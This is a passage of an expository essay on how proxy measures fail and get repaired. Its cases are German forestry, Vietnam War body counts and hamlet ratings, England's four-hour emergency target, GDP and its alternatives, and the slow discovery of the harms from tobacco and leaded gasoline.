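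These figures all measure timber, which was already in the tables, and leave out the villagers' losses and the risk that trees of one species and age will all die together. In a *Science* article excerpted in Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022), the journalist Gabriel Popkin described a hillside in eastern Germany that had been green with neat rows of spruce four years earlier and was now covered in brambles. Climate change triggered the dieback, so the planting was not the only cause. But a yield table based on ordinary years does not account for such a loss, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart.

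Scott saw the same ambition, on a much larger scale, in planned cities and collective farms. He called it high modernism, which *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* describes as extreme confidence in scientific progress and in "the rational design of social order". He thought this confidence did the most harm when a powerful state held it and society was too weak to resist.

### The body count

The Vietnam War had few front lines, so American commanders could not judge their progress by the ground they took. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted statistics instead. In a 1971 speech, the pollster Daniel Yankelovich described what he called the McNamara fallacy in four steps:

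1. Measure whatever is easy to measure.
2. Disregard the rest, or give it an arbitrary number.
3. Presume that what is hard to measure isn't important.
4. Conclude that it doesn't exist.

He thought only the first step was reasonable, and then only up to a point. In one well-known story, an air force general told McNamara that his list of indicators left out the feelings of ordinary Vietnamese people. McNamara reportedly penciled them in, then erased them because he couldn't measure them.

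*The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the Vietnam War, describes how American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols in 1964 by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols moved to waters crowded with boats, where searching was quick, and away from places where they were more likely to find the enemy.

In Vietnam, the American military used the body count to judge whether the communists were losing soldiers faster than they could replace them. Headquarters added 28 to every 100 enemy dead that units reported, and 35 by 1967, to allow for wounded men who would die later or never fight again. Officers who reported low counts hurt their chances of promotion, and many invented numbers or included civilians. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces against Iraq, said that he and other officers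 "all knew that we had lied about body count".

Even so, *The War in Numbers* argues that the overall total may not have been too high, because shelling, bombing and disease killed many soldiers whom the Americans never counted, and these deaths roughly balanced the invented ones. The count was still of little use for running the war. If one battalion invents 200 deaths and another misses 200, the total is right, but a general who compares the two will promote the wrong commander and copy the wrong tactics.

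### What officials knew

The archives suggest that many officials knew how weak the statistics on the Vietnam War were, contrary to the popular story that McNamara was misled by them. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics McNamara trusted to show that the war was going badly. McNamara was furious and asked the secretary of state to make sure it never happened again. By December he admitted that the bureau's conclusion was right.

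The Pentagon also paid for evidence that wasn't statistical. RAND, a research institute that worked for it, began interviewing prisoners and defectors in 1964. Its first team found the insurgents committed and disciplined. A later team under Leon Gouré reported that bombing was wearing them down. Officials preferred that finding, but some of Gouré's colleagues disputed it. Evidently, interview findings could also be skewed toward good news. In his 2011 book *No Sure Victory*, the historian Gregory Daddis argues that the army was hampered more by having too many indicators, with no agreement on which of them meant progress, than by any one bad number.

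The clearest failure to correct an error involved estimates of enemy strength. From January 1966 to October 1967, the American headquarters in Saigon reported 39,175 communist political workers, a figure based on almost no study. By May 1967 its intelligence chief was ready to double that number and to raise the figures for guerrillas and militia by more than half. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, blocked the change because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react. The CIA then pressed for higher figures, with analysts' estimates heading well above 400,000 when the published total was 297,000. Headquarters raised some of its figures that October but dropped the militias and political workers from the total, which fell to 235,852.

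The pressure soon affected the count of regular troops too. On January 31, 1968, as communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive, headquarters listed 55,744 soldiers in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July it accepted that there had been 93,501, which meant the original count was about 40 percent too low. *The War in Numbers* suggests that people might have taken warnings of an offensive more seriously if the count had been honest.

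### Grading hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967, was a serious attempt to find a better measure than deaths. Each month, American district advisers graded every hamlet they covered on security, government, economy and public services. Overall ratings ran from A, for hamlets firmly under government control, down to E, with a separate category, VC, for hamlets the communists controlled outright.

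| Report | Hamlets rated | Rated A, B or C | Rated VC |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 11,830 | 40% | 3,880 |
| January 1968 | 11,846 | 45% | 3,838 |
| May 1968 | 11,563 | 40% | 4,002 |
| January 1969 | 11,347 | 60% | 2,850 |
| January 1970 | 11,340 | 81% | 599 |

These shares come from the counts in *The War in Numbers*, where ratings of A, B and C represent reasonable government control. The shares exclude unrated hamlets. Counting all 1,668 unrated hamlets in January 1969 as insecure would lower that month's share from 60 to 53 percent.

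The system gave no warning of Tet, but it didn't show a war nearly won either. Around the start of the offensive, almost a third of the rated hamlets were still under communist control. The ratings described who held each hamlet and were never designed to show how many troops the enemy could gather to attack a city.

The army also paid outsiders to check the ratings. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) describes how Vietnamese interviewers questioned 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. Analysts turned the answers into grades and compared them with the advisers' grades. The correlation was 0.07 with residents and 0.35 with hamlet chiefs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On security alone, the correlation with the chiefs was 0.53. Pool and colleagues called the system "basically sound" for following trends across districts and the country,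 though not for judging single hamlets on particular points.

That verdict seems generous. The chiefs belonged to the government whose progress the ratings measured, so their agreement isn't much of an independent check. The interviewers also couldn't enter any hamlet rated E or VC. But about four-fifths of the hamlets they visited were rated B or C, and so little variation lowers the correlation even if the advisers are good judges. Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers inflated their grades over time, whereas *The War in Numbers* says that officers often did so to help their careers. It still describes the ratings as more realistic than the body count. Later researchers have also found the ratings informative. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, which is based on them, found that killings of civilians depended on which side controlled the territory, as existing theories predicted.

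Pool and colleagues averaged the grades, which caused a further problem. With A worth 5 and E worth 1, a hamlet with D for security and B for development averages 3, the middle grade, C. But a new school doesn't make up for guerrillas who come at night and kill the teacher. Averaging treats security and development as substitutes, like the square roots in the three-good example, but their combined value may be closer to the product.

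The army kept revising the system, and the US National Archives (NARA) lists new versions from 1969 and 1971. In the 1969 version, advisers answered factual questions and a computer in Saigon worked out the grades, using weights the advisers didn't know. This was a clever fix because it made it harder to aim for a particular grade. But the hamlet ratings did not measure whether South Vietnam's government could survive without American help. By 1972 the war was becoming more conventional, and in 1975 South Vietnam fell to a North Vietnamese army with tanks.

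### Four hours in the emergency department

In the early 2000s, the government told hospitals in England that patients should leave the emergency department within four hours of arriving, whether they went home or to a ward. It eventually required hospitals to meet this limit for 98 percent of patients, published each hospital's results, and put managers' jobs at risk if they missed the target. A stay of three hours and 59 minutes counted as a success and one two minutes longer as a failure, regardless of how ill the patients were.

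Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). The share of patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 percent in 2002 to about 5 percent in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming in. But they also found reports of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock wouldn't start. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. Bevan and Hood argued that such a system works only if the part it measures can stand for the whole and managers can't easily cheat.

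Steven Kelman and John Friedman looked for the expected side effects of the four-hour target in 2009 and found no evidence of them. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later found both distortion and a large benefit. Hospital records showed a spike in patients leaving just before four hours. The researchers estimated what waits would have been without the target and concluded that it shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people, partly to meet the target. Yet deaths among affected patients fell by about 14 percent, apparently because they were treated sooner. The study was not a randomized trial, and its results depend on how accurately the researchers estimated waits without the target. The fall in deaths is still much better evidence of benefit than shorter recorded waits, because hospitals can't hide a death by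 moving the patient to another ward.

At Stafford Hospital, pressure to meet targets and save money contributed to appalling neglect. Patients' relatives campaigned for an investigation, and unusually high death rates helped persuade the regulator to open one in 2008, too late for many patients. Targets also can't make up for a shortage of beds or doctors. The government lowered the four-hour standard for emergency departments to 95 percent of patients in 2010, and England as a whole has not met it since 2015.

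### The case for counting people

Smallpox campaigns show how much good officials can do when they can find and count people. In India, officials at first counted vaccinations, but health workers could reach a high count by vaccinating the same schoolchildren repeatedly, and outbreaks continued. The World Health Organization's program then counted cases instead. Workers searched house to house and vaccinated everyone around each patient. Measuring the disease rather than the effort against it worked, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

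Censuses help governments decide where to put schools and how to divide seats in parliament. Governments can also check a census for gaps. After the 2020 US census, a separate survey estimated that it had missed about 5 percent of Hispanic residents. But information about where people live is just as useful to a state that wants to kill them. Under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office made a map of where the city's Jews lived, which James C. Scott reproduces in *Seeing Like a State*.

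Famine relief also depends on numbers. From the 1880s, Indian officials watched for signs such as rising grain prices, then offered paid work and took the number who turned up as evidence of need, since people willing to break stones all day for a little food were probably hungry. In China in 1958, local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced 375 million tons of grain when the true figure was about 200 million, and it took grain from villages that had none to spare. Tens of millions died. Better counting would have saved lives, which is a point in favor of legibility.

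Scott might accept much of this. He writes that he is "emphatically not making a blanket case" against planning, only against planning that leaves no room for local knowledge. DeLong still asks why he began with failed forestry rather than with English agriculture, where systematic experiments taught farmers how to keep their land productive. The criticism is fair, because a collection of failures can show how legibility goes wrong but not how often. The older forestry studies had the same weakness.

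### Who gained from the repair

South Australia's pine growers could compare two crops on the same land, and they made more money once they knew why the second was worse. In Saigon, the CIA had a better estimate of enemy strength months before Tet, but the people who controlled the published figure expected to suffer for correcting it. An independent check therefore led to a correction only if someone with the power to change the measure wanted the bad news, or faced outsiders who could insist on it, as the relatives in Stafford eventually did.

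Much of what went wrong in Vietnam, including the false body counts and the low estimates of enemy strength, was visible failure that powerful people chose not to correct, rather than drift in Christiano's sense. The hamlet ratings come closer to drift, because the army kept improving them while the outcome of the war came to depend on something else.

German forestry is the best example of drift among these cases. Foresters could repair the loss of timber because they sold timber. The villagers who lost their firewood and fodder had little say in the plan, and the later owners who lost whole hillsides of spruce hadn't been born yet.

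## Whether societies have managed to repair GDP

German foresters recorded timber in their tables but left out the firewood that villagers gathered. Gross domestic product (GDP) is roughly the value of everything a country produces for sale in a year plus the cost of its public services, and it has similar gaps on a much larger scale. Economists knew about some of the largest gaps when they first drew up official figures for national income in the 1930s, and they have proposed many repairs since. GDP is therefore a good test of whether people can fix a dominant proxy with known faults.

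### What GDP counts and leaves out

GDP leaves out the cooking, cleaning and child care that people do for their families. It also counts the sale of a natural resource as production without subtracting the loss of the resource. Suppose an island produces $90 million of ordinary goods and services a year. Loggers also cut $10 million of timber, at no cost to themselves, from a forest that won't grow back. Parents spend 2 million hours looking after their children, which would cost $15 an hour to buy. The next year, the loggers cut twice as much timber. A quarter of the child care moves to a nursery, where the same parents look after the same children for pay.

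| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output | 90 | 90 |
| Timber | 10 | 20 |
| Paid child care | 0 | 7.5 |
| GDP | 100 | 117.5 |
| Unpaid child care | 30 | 22.5 |
| Loss of forest | −10 | −20 |
| Adjusted total | 120 | 120 |

GDP grows by 17.5 percent, although the children get no more care than before and the extra timber is something the islanders already owned.

In 1932 the US Senate ordered an official estimate of national income. Its sponsor wanted more public spending to fight the Depression and needed better information on where to direct it, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020). The economist Simon Kuznets led the work, which appeared as the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). He warned Congress that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of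 national income" (quoted in the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, 2026). In other passages, reproduced in Prime Economics' *Origins of National Income*, he complains that people too often infer that a country with twice the income is twice as well off or can carry twice the debt.

Kuznets left out housework on purpose. He thought its volume across 30 million families "must be imposing indeed" but considered it part of family life rather than the nation's business (Conversable Economist, *What's the Value of US Household Production*, 2017). It is still missing only partly because it is hard to measure. National accounts already include guesses about the value of things nobody sells, such as the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes, and the economist Nancy Folbre points out that some of these guesses also rest on tenuous assumptions. She attributes the omission more to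 economists' doubts that family care and paid care can replace each other.

The first big change to the measure made it a worse guide to welfare. According to the economist Diane Coyle, quoted in Bet On It's *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets*, Kuznets had wanted to subtract spending on weapons. But with war approaching, the American government needed to know how much the economy could produce in total, and a measure that showed the economy shrinking as arms production grew was no use for that. By the late 1960s the measure's faults were a public controversy. Moss's *Introduction* to a book from a conference planned in 1969 lists critics' complaints that the pursuit of growth damaged the environment and that the richest countries didn't always have the longest lives or the least crime.

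### Indices, surveys and balance sheets

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme introduced in 1990, adds health and education to income. It turns each into a score between 0 and 1:

Health = (L − 20) / 65

Education = ½ (M/15 + X/18)

Income = (ln Y − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

HDI = (Health × Education × Income)^(1/3)

L is life expectancy, M is the average adult's years of schooling, X is the years of schooling a child starting now can expect, and Y is national income per person in dollars, adjusted for local prices. A country with a life expectancy of 72, 9 years of adult schooling, 14.4 expected years and an income of $10,000 scores 0.80 for life expectancy, 0.70 for schooling and 0.70 for income, which gives an HDI of 0.73. Until 2010 the UN averaged the three scores, so a higher income score could make up for a lower life expectancy score point for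 point. Multiplying the scores makes a very low one harder to offset, much as a missing good lowered the result more in the product column of the three-good example.

The formula also implies dollar values for a year of life that few people would defend. Where people earn $1,000 a year and live to 60, an extra year of life raises the index as much as an extra $59 of annual income. Where they earn $50,000 and live to 80, an extra year raises it as much as about $5,500 of annual income. The economist Martin Ravallion criticized the 2010 formula for this. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, in *Counting What Counts* (2026), praises equal weights like the HDI's as easy to communicate but calls them "essentially arbitrary".

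Life-satisfaction surveys avoid the problem by letting each person do the weighing. The polling company Gallup asks about 1,000 people in most countries to picture a ladder numbered from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life for them, and to say which step they are on. The average answer reflects things that no statistician thought to include, but it misses losses that people have got used to, as the health surveys in Bihar did.

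In 2009 a commission that the French president had set up under Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended shifting attention from production to well-being, and using several indicators to do it. They compared a single number to a dashboard dial that combines a car's speed with its remaining fuel, which would be no help to the driver. Two years later the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, launched its Better Life Index, which covers eleven topics including housing, jobs and safety. It rescales each indicator as

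(country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value),

reversing the scale where less is better, and visitors to its website choose how much each topic counts. This is an honest response to contestedness. But a government that does badly on one visitor's weights can always point to another's.

Inclusive wealth measures what a country owns instead of what it earns:

W = p_K·K + p_H·H + p_N·N.

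K is produced capital such as roads and machines, H is human capital such as education and health, and N is natural capital. The prices p are estimates of how much an extra unit of each adds to well-being, now and later. If W per person falls, the country is living off its assets. The island's logging in year 2 would lower N by $20 million, and W would fall unless the islanders invested the proceeds in assets worth at least as much. *The Economics of Biodiversity*, a 2021 review by the economist Partha Dasgupta for the British Treasury, reported that between 1992 and 2014 the world's produced capital per person doubled while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 percent.

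Because W is a sum, enough new schools can make up for any amount of lost forest. The UN expert group worries that this creates a "sustainability mirage", and it wants separate indicators for environmental limits. It also says statisticians still have to work out the prices of environmental assets, among other things.

The last repair is to the official accounts. Countries calculate GDP under a common set of rules, the System of National Accounts, and the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new version in 2025. It treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production, so statisticians will subtract the island's lost forest from *net* domestic product. GDP itself will still rise when the loggers cut more. Unpaid care stays out of both figures, although the new rules encourage countries to estimate it in supplementary accounts. The target for full implementation is 2030, but the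 UN expert group thinks many countries will find it hard to meet.

### Thirty-one indicators and no headline

The UN Secretary-General appointed the expert group in May 2025, after member states asked for a limited number of indicators to complement GDP. Its report, published a year later, proposes 31 indicators, nearly half of them from the UN's existing Sustainable Development Goals. The 31 include household income, life satisfaction, loneliness, the share of time people spend on unpaid care, and how much of a country's original biodiversity is intact.

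The group couldn't agree on a single number to put beside GDP, but it describes two candidates. One adjusts household income for inequality. A simple version would be

y × (1 − G) / (1 − G₀),

where y is income per person, G is the Gini index of inequality (0 if everyone has the same income, 1 if one person has it all) and G₀ is a fixed reference level. With G₀ at 0.36, a country with an income of $20,000 would score about $21,900 if its Gini index were 0.30 and $17,200 if it were 0.45. The other candidate also marks a country down for poor health or a poor environment. It needs weights that reflect what people actually prefer, and for several of the components nobody has estimated them.

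Member states broadly welcomed the report, according to the United Nations (2026), but pointed to gaps in their data and the cost of filling them. More than 160 governments, organizations and others then sent in comments. Some wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single composite index. In November 2026, Spain and Malaysia, which lead the negotiations, published a roadmap toward a General Assembly resolution.

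The lack of a headline figure matters because people the group consulted warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default. Several of the 31 indicators also run two to four years late, while GDP comes out every quarter. Nearly 80 percent of countries have data on violence by intimate partners, for example, but only for 2018, which is of little use to a finance minister preparing next year's budget.

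### Publishing a number and steering by it

Governments have been publishing alternatives to GDP for more than thirty years. Establishing that they use these indicators to make decisions is harder, because it requires showing that a different value would have led to a different decision.

New Zealand went further than most countries. From 2011, under a government led by the center-right National Party, its Treasury developed a framework for measuring living standards. In 2019 Jacinda Ardern's Labour government presented a Wellbeing Budget with priorities such as mental health and child poverty. A 2020 law required governments to state the wellbeing objectives behind each budget and the Treasury to report on wellbeing every four years. *Beyond the Bottom Line*, a September 2026 opinion piece from Waatea News, counts five wellbeing budgets under Labour.

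It is unclear how much of the spending was due to the framework. The 2019 budget put NZ$1.9 billion into mental health, but Labour had campaigned on the issue, and a 2018 public inquiry had called for more services. The government might have spent the money without the framework.

The New Zealand National Party returned to power in late 2023. In March 2026, Parliament passed the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, which repealed the wellbeing objectives from July 1. When it passed, the finance minister, Nicola Willis, said the Treasury should focus on economic and fiscal advice rather than "hazy feel-good ideas", according to the party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026). Governments must still state their objectives for spending, revenue, the balance between them, debt and net worth.

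The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement Public Finance Act Amendment Bill Strengthening Fiscal Responsibility* (2025) made a reasonable argument for the repeal, which was that the Treasury's wellbeing report duplicated other agencies' work and could go "with the least impact". The New Zealand Council of Christian Social Services (2025), which opposed the change, told Parliament that the Treasury had called wellbeing analysis "economics done well" in 2022. If dropping the report has little impact, it probably had little influence on policy. The UN expert group's report, published a month after the repeal became law, still cites New Zealand's wellbeing budgets as an example of how such measures gain lasting influence.

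Wales has kept its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, which sets seven goals, requires public bodies to take all reasonable steps toward them, and uses national indicators to track progress. A Future Generations Commissioner can review decisions and make recommendations but can't overrule anyone. In a 2019 dispute over a school closure, a High Court judge treated the duty as a broad aspiration that did not give individuals enforceable rights.

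That year the Welsh government also dropped plans for a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion and crossed protected wetlands. A planning inspector had recommended building it, and the commissioner had argued against it. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had, but he also said the government couldn't afford the road. This is about the best single piece of evidence that the act changed a decision, though the concern about affordability makes it ambiguous.

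Few good studies test how these laws affect overall spending. A convincing one would compare budgets in Wales or New Zealand, before and after the change, with those of similar places that passed no such law. The pandemic disrupted budgets everywhere within a year of New Zealand's first attempt, which makes the comparison difficult. The UN expert group argues from experience in several countries that indicators last when governments build them into budgeting and daily administration. That is plausible, but the group describes how governments have adopted indicators and doesn't measure what changed as a result.

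Britain's Treasury has used a more direct method since 2021, when its guidance on appraising projects began allowing officials to value a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, at about £13,000 if it lasts a year. If evening foot patrols raised the satisfaction of a million residents by 0.01 points, they would be worth £130 million a year, which officials could compare with the cost of the patrols. But people's ratings of their life satisfaction typically have a standard deviation of about 2, so by the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a change of 0.01 would take about 640,000 people in each of two groups. Officials can therefore use the method more easily for large effects on few people, such as those of unemployment, than for the diffuse goods that GDP also misses.

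### Whether GDP is good enough

One explanation for GDP's survival is that it works fairly well, ranking most countries' living standards about right. Across countries, the correlation between average life satisfaction and the logarithm of GDP per person is around 0.8, and the correlation for life expectancy is similar. Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built a measure of welfare from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality, and reported in 2016 that its correlation with GDP per person was 0.98. The UN expert group itself says that growth indirectly lengthens lives by paying for hospitals and schools.

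GDP would be a worse guide to whether a particular country was improving. Jones and Klenow found that France had 67 percent of American income per person but 92 percent of American welfare, mainly because the French lived longer, worked less and were more equal. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes explained only 10 to 25 percent of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s, and that factors such as better public health explained most of the rest. In Northern America, healthy life expectancy stopped rising in the early 2010s and began to fall before the pandemic, while GDP kept growing.

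The correlations also come from economies in which most people live on wages and governments tax them to pay for services. If AI systems produced much of a country's output without many workers, GDP could grow a great deal without the gains reaching hospitals or households. The correlations would then break down under conditions unlike those in which they were observed, which is called extremal Goodhart. The UN expert group says that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone would be "myopic".

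The less flattering explanation is that too much depends on GDP for anyone to replace it. European Union rules limit deficits to 3 percent of GDP and debt to 60 percent. Lenders use GDP to judge whether a country can repay, the inference Kuznets warned about. UN Secretary-General António Guterres objects, in the Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026), that this practice ignores what a country owns and how it uses the money it borrows. The expert group adds that politicians have little incentive to adopt measures with many dimensions.

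Elections are a weaker part of this explanation. The political scientist George Ward studied four decades of European elections and found that average life satisfaction predicted the governing parties' share of the vote better than economic growth did. Voters evidently respond to things that GDP leaves out, whatever statistics their governments publish.

GDP is also the right number for some purposes. Prime Economics calculates that if output falls by £100 billion and each pound of public spending raises it by £2.50, the government needs to spend £40 billion to make up the loss. Adding unpaid care to the total would make that calculation less clear. A lender to a government also has good reason to look at market income, because the government can't tax a parent for looking after her own child.

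Statisticians can act quickly when GDP fails in these uses. In 2015 several multinational companies moved patents and other assets to Ireland, and Irish GDP appeared to grow by 26 percent in a year. This made Ireland's debt look far more affordable than it was. By 2017 the Irish statistics office had published a modified measure of national income that removes much of the distortion, and the finance ministry now reports the country's debt against it. GDP still excludes unpaid care nine decades after Kuznets described the omission, which has never caused a finance ministry comparable trouble.

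## How long hidden harms took to surface: tobacco, leaded gasoline and social media

Economists knew from the start that GDP left out unpaid care. The harm from cigarettes and leaded gasoline was less obvious, and hundreds of millions of people were exposed to one or the other before scientists could show how severe it was. Governments eventually acted against both. They have begun to act against social media too, although scientists still disagree about how much it harms teenagers.

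The table gives dates for five points in each case. The numbers in parentheses are years from the first credible warning, with a minus sign for anything earlier.

| | Tobacco (US) | Leaded gasoline (US) | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass exposure | about 1920 (−19) | about 1935 (+10) | about 2010 (−7) |
| First credible warning | 1939 | 1925 | 2017 |
| Scientific settlement | 1964 (+25) | 1990 (+65) | not settled |
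| Binding correction | 1971 (+32) | 1974 (+49) | 2025 (+8) |
| Measured decline | about 1991 (+52) | 1980 (+55) | none shown yet |
| From exposure to correction | 51 years | 39 years | 15 years |

Several of these dates are judgment calls. According to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, Isaac Adler named tobacco as a possible cause in 1912, in the first monograph on lung cancer. The first strong studies in English appeared in 1950. Americans waited 59 years for a binding correction if Adler's book counts as the first warning, or 21 if the 1950 studies do, instead of 32.

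### Cigarettes and lung cancer

Americans smoked about 50 cigarettes per adult in 1900 and well over 600 in 1920. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so the deaths came later. In Britain, the disease became six times as common among men over 45 between 1930 and 1945, according to *Medicine and the Public*, a history of British policy on smoking. The rise was fairly easy to see because doctors certified the cause of most deaths, but it was harder to link to smoking. Better diagnosis or car exhaust, which men breathed more than women did, could have produced the same rise, as *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* explains.

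German researchers compared lung cancer patients with healthy people in 1939 and 1943, and found that most of the patients smoked. Scientists writing in English rarely cited these studies until much later, partly because of the war. In Britain the pathologist Ernest Kennaway also pointed to cigarettes, but few doctors then accepted a correlation as evidence of a cause.

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill suspected tarmac or car fumes when they began their own study in London, according to *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors*. They compared 709 hospital patients who had lung cancer with 709 who didn't, matching each pair by sex and age. This is a case-control study, which starts from the disease and looks back for differences in exposure. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The odds ratio is

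(647 × 27) / (2 × 622) ≈ 14,

so the odds of lung cancer were about 14 times as high for smokers.

That figure is very rough because it depends on two men. Doll and Hill had hardly any nonsmokers to compare with smokers. They got firmer evidence from how much people smoked. Among the male smokers, 26 percent of those with lung cancer smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, against 13.5 percent of the others. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham published similar results from the United States the same year. Only 1.3 percent of their 605 men with lung cancer had smoked little or nothing, compared with 14.6 percent of 780 male patients without cancer.

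Critics had two reasonable objections. Patients with a lung disease might remember their smoking differently, so Doll and Hill asked 40,701 British doctors about their habits and then tracked what they died of. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who also advised the tobacco industry, suggested that certain genes might make people both smoke and develop cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that if such genes were the only reason smokers got lung cancer ten times as often as non-smokers, the genes would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers, and nobody had found a difference like that.

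The cigarette companies worked to keep open the question of whether smoking causes cancer. In January 1954 they placed a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 American newspapers, promising to fund research into smoking and health. The committee they set up spent much of its money studying other possible causes of cancer. Someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

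By then the US Surgeon General's advisory committee had settled the main question, whether smoking causes lung cancer. In 1964 it reviewed 25 case-control studies, which together gave an odds ratio of 5.43, and seven studies that followed people over time, in which smokers died of lung cancer 10.8 times as often as non-smokers. The committee dismissed two studies by the American Tobacco Company that had found no extra deaths. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* explains that the company had compared tobacco workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and didn't know which workers smoked.

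The decline in smoking that followed partly supports the optimist, since many people quit simply because they had learned that smoking was harmful. American cigarette consumption per adult peaked in 1963, well before any law did much to reduce it. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and under 12 percent in 2022. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) reports that 80 percent of British men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30 percent did by 2005.

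Congress acted more slowly. From 1966 it required a mild warning on cigarette packs but barred the states from requiring a stronger one, and cigarette advertising stayed legal on television and radio until 1971. The Surgeon General's fiftieth-anniversary report in 2014 estimated that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964. Of the four links in the chain from a loss to its repair, attribution failed until 1950. After that the weak link was power, and the answer also came too late for anyone who was already addicted.

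### Lead in gasoline

In 1921 the engineer Thomas Midgley discovered that the additive tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, and gasoline containing it went on sale in 1923. In 1924, workers who handled the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to lose their sanity. Four-fifths of the affected workers had convulsions and five died, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

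The manufacturer suspended sales, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that year that exhaust would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before people understood the danger. An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio and found no good grounds for a ban. Its members knew that seven months was too short to rule out slow poisoning, and they urged the government to continue the research at public expense, but Congress never paid for it.

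For about four decades, most of the evidence on leaded gasoline came from Robert Kehoe, a doctor whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from the makers of the lead additive. He argued that people had always had lead in their bodies, that they excreted about as much as they took in, and that it did no harm below roughly 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood. To show that lead was natural, he tested villagers in Mexico who lived far from traffic. He found lead in their bodies, but they also ate from lead-glazed pottery. Kehoe said he would change his mind if someone showed him evidence of harm, but hardly anyone else had the money to look for it.

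An independent check finally came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who needed to measure tiny amounts of lead to date the Earth and kept finding his samples contaminated by lead from his surroundings. In 1965 he argued that the level Kehoe considered normal was only typical, and was about 100 times the natural level. The fisheries scientists Pauly described made a similar mistake about baselines, but Patterson could correct this one with old ice and uncontaminated rock. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the pre-industrial blood lead level at 0.016 micrograms per deciliter. In the late 1970s, 99.8 percent of young American children had more than 5 micrograms per deciliter.

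Officials still considered these children safe. According to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, the US Centers for Disease Control used 60 micrograms as its threshold for concern in the 1970s because visible symptoms begin at about that level. Herbert Needleman, a pediatrician, looked for smaller effects. He collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, measured the lead in them, and gave IQ tests to 58 children with high levels and 100 with low levels. None had ever had symptoms of lead poisoning. In 1979 he reported that the high-lead group scored 4.5 points lower after adjusting for family background. Teachers also rated children with more lead as more distractible and disorganized.

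IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so 4.5 points is 0.3 standard deviations. By the earlier rule of thumb, reliably detecting a difference that size takes about 180 children in each group. Needleman's study was smaller, and the industry could fairly say that one study wasn't enough. In 1990 he and a colleague combined twelve studies and found the same pattern, so the table gives 1990 as the date of settlement. Later work suggested that the worst of the damage occurred below the threshold, where it had been missed. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study that estimated a loss of 7.4 IQ points as blood lead rises from 0 to 10 micrograms, and only another 2.5 points between 10 and 30.

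Wentworth describes lead as a harm that could show up only after decades of large-scale use, which seems too generous to the people in charge. In 1943 two Boston doctors reported that children who had apparently recovered from lead poisoning still did badly at school, and someone could have followed that up with a cruder version of Needleman's study. Part of the problem was that the harm took time to appear, but for forty years the people with the money to investigate also had a reason not to.

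The United States began removing lead from gasoline before the science on its harms was settled, mainly to protect catalytic converters, which carmakers were starting to fit to new cars to reduce smog. Lead ruins a converter, so most large gas stations had to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to reduce lead on health grounds, but the industry fought that rule in court until 1976. As drivers burned less lead, the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980. That drop was hard to dispute, and it helped persuade the agency to cut the lead permitted in gasoline by about 90 percent in 1985.

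Other countries took much longer, even though they could learn from the American results. Researchers in Shanghai studied local children from 1988 to 1996, and the city began to phase out leaded gasoline in 1997. The share of children with more than 10 micrograms then fell from 57.8 to 25.7 percent in a year, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

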